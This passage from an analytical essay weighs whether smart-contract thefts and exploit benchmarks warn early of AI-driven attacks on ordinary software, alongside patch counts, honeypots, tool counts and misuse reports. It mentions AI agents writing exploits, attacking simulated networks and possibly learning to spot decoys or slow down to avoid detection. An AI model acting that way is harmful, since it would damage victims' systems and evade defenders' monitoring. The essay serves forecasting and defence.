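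Growth rates do not clearly show whether models are improving faster at exploiting contracts or ordinary software. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, about two months apart, ExploitGym successes rose tenfold through the intended flaws and sixfold overall. Those rises imply doubling times of roughly 0.6 and 0.75 months, close to the 0.7 months that Cheng and colleagues found for recent revenue on SCONE-bench. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the ExploitGym figures count successes while the SCONE-bench figure measures dollars. But once models could write exploits for ordinary software at all, they seem to have improved at about the same pace as on contracts.

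Mythos Preview had the highest score on all three benchmarks. This fits the argument about shared skills, though a model that is better at most tasks would probably lead on any difficult programming test. A stronger check would be whether, among models of similar general ability, those that do unusually well on contracts also do unusually well on browsers.

The autumn attacks did not require exploits this difficult. Smart contract tests may therefore give early warning of new exploits for well-defended software, but not of intrusions through stolen passwords and unpatched servers. Cheng and colleagues expected models like Mythos Preview to become widely available between November 2026 and May 2027, which allows a more direct test. If crypto thefts give early warning, thefts that use newly discovered contract flaws should rise before attacks that use newly written browser or kernel exploits.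 A rise in the browser and kernel attacks while the contract thefts stayed flat would be strong evidence against this hypothesis.

Researchers can also directly measure how well AI agents attack networks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models solved the hardest simulated network the UK AI Security Institute had built, which had no deliberately planted flaw. It says the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" on December 1. Judging what agents can do to company networks takes fewer assumptions with such a test than with one on smart contracts.

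### Other possible indicators

#### Patches and time to attack

The number of patches that software makers published rose before the autumn attacks. Among the 21 organisations that Epoch AI examined, the number of serious publicly recorded flaws was already well above its 2025 level in April. NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Patch counts therefore provided a warning at about the same time as the DeFi record, and they cover the software that other organisations use.

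A rise in patches can lead to fewer attacks or to more, depending on how quickly users update. Each patch removes a flaw for everyone who installs it, but attackers can also learn from it where to look in systems that have not installed it.

For that reason, the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack that uses it may be more informative. Token prices do not affect this interval, and an AI agent that writes exploits quickly should shorten it. But the recorded date of the first attack is the date when someone first noticed one, so better monitoring can also shorten the measured interval. Flaws that attackers use before disclosure need separate treatment because their interval is negative.

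The security company Sophos (2026) reports that AI is shortening attack timelines. Its chief technology officer, John Peterson, describes how fast attackers develop, test and revise their tools, which is related to the disclosure interval but not the same. Sophos also sells protection against these attacks. An independent series using the same rules each month would be better evidence.

Another measure is the share of breaches that begin with a software flaw. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual breach report, in which this share rose from 20% to 31% in a year and overtook that of stolen credentials. If the number of other breaches had stayed constant, breaches through software flaws would have risen by about 80%. But the share would also rise if companies had just got better at blocking the use of stolen passwords. An annual figure also arrives too late to warn of a change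 that takes a few months.

#### Honeypots and counts of attack tools

A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is suspicious. Its main advantage over a blockchain is that it records failed attempts, the factor that forecasters of AI theft know least about.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated servers for running language models. Over 84 days ending on September 20, the decoys received 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most were automated attempts to find out what was on the servers, but some tried to take them over or use them to mine cryptocurrency. One address sent 63,690 requests, or 22% of the total, so a single busy source could look like a wave of attacks. The number of distinct addresses is a steadier measure, although one attacker can use many.

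The study measured attacks on AI servers regardless of who or what carried them out. An early-warning series would need to separate AI agents from ordinary scripts. The FBI says signs of an agent include rapidly changing failed requests and immediately using newly found passwords. Honeypots that accept fake passwords and respond realistically could help detect such behaviour, but agents may learn to recognise decoys or act more slowly as they improve.

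Researchers can also count attack tools. By early November they had found more than 1,600 publicly reachable control panels for ARTEX. A later count, covering June 1 to November 24, found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the program on October 8. The two counts may have used different methods, so they do not establish a fivefold rise in a few weeks. Some panels also belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and the counts miss private installations. Still, they give some indication of how many people have an attack tool, which benchmarks and theft records do not.

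#### Security firms' workload

Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms have more incidents than they can handle and blame AI, while others do not see the same strain. Workload is a late indicator because clients usually call after an attack. It also depends on how many investigators a firm employs and how alarmed its clients are. A firm that turns clients away may record fewer cases than it would with more staff, so the number of requests for help would be a better measure than completed investigations.

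#### AI companies' misuse reports

Anthropic's account of the August 2025 extortion campaign was published about a year before the autumn rise, a longer lead than any crypto data series gave. Misuse reports can also show that an AI agent took part, which can rarely be shown for a smart contract theft.

These reports cover only the cases that companies choose to publish, so a rise in cases could mean more misuse, better detection or a decision to say more. The criminals whom CrowdStrike found using downloaded models would not appear in them. Companies could make the reports more useful by publishing monthly counts, under fixed rules, of the accounts they closed for attacks on computer systems and how many of those accounts targeted smart contracts. Researchers could then check whether attempts on contracts rise before attempts on other software, without waiting for either kind of attack to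 succeed.
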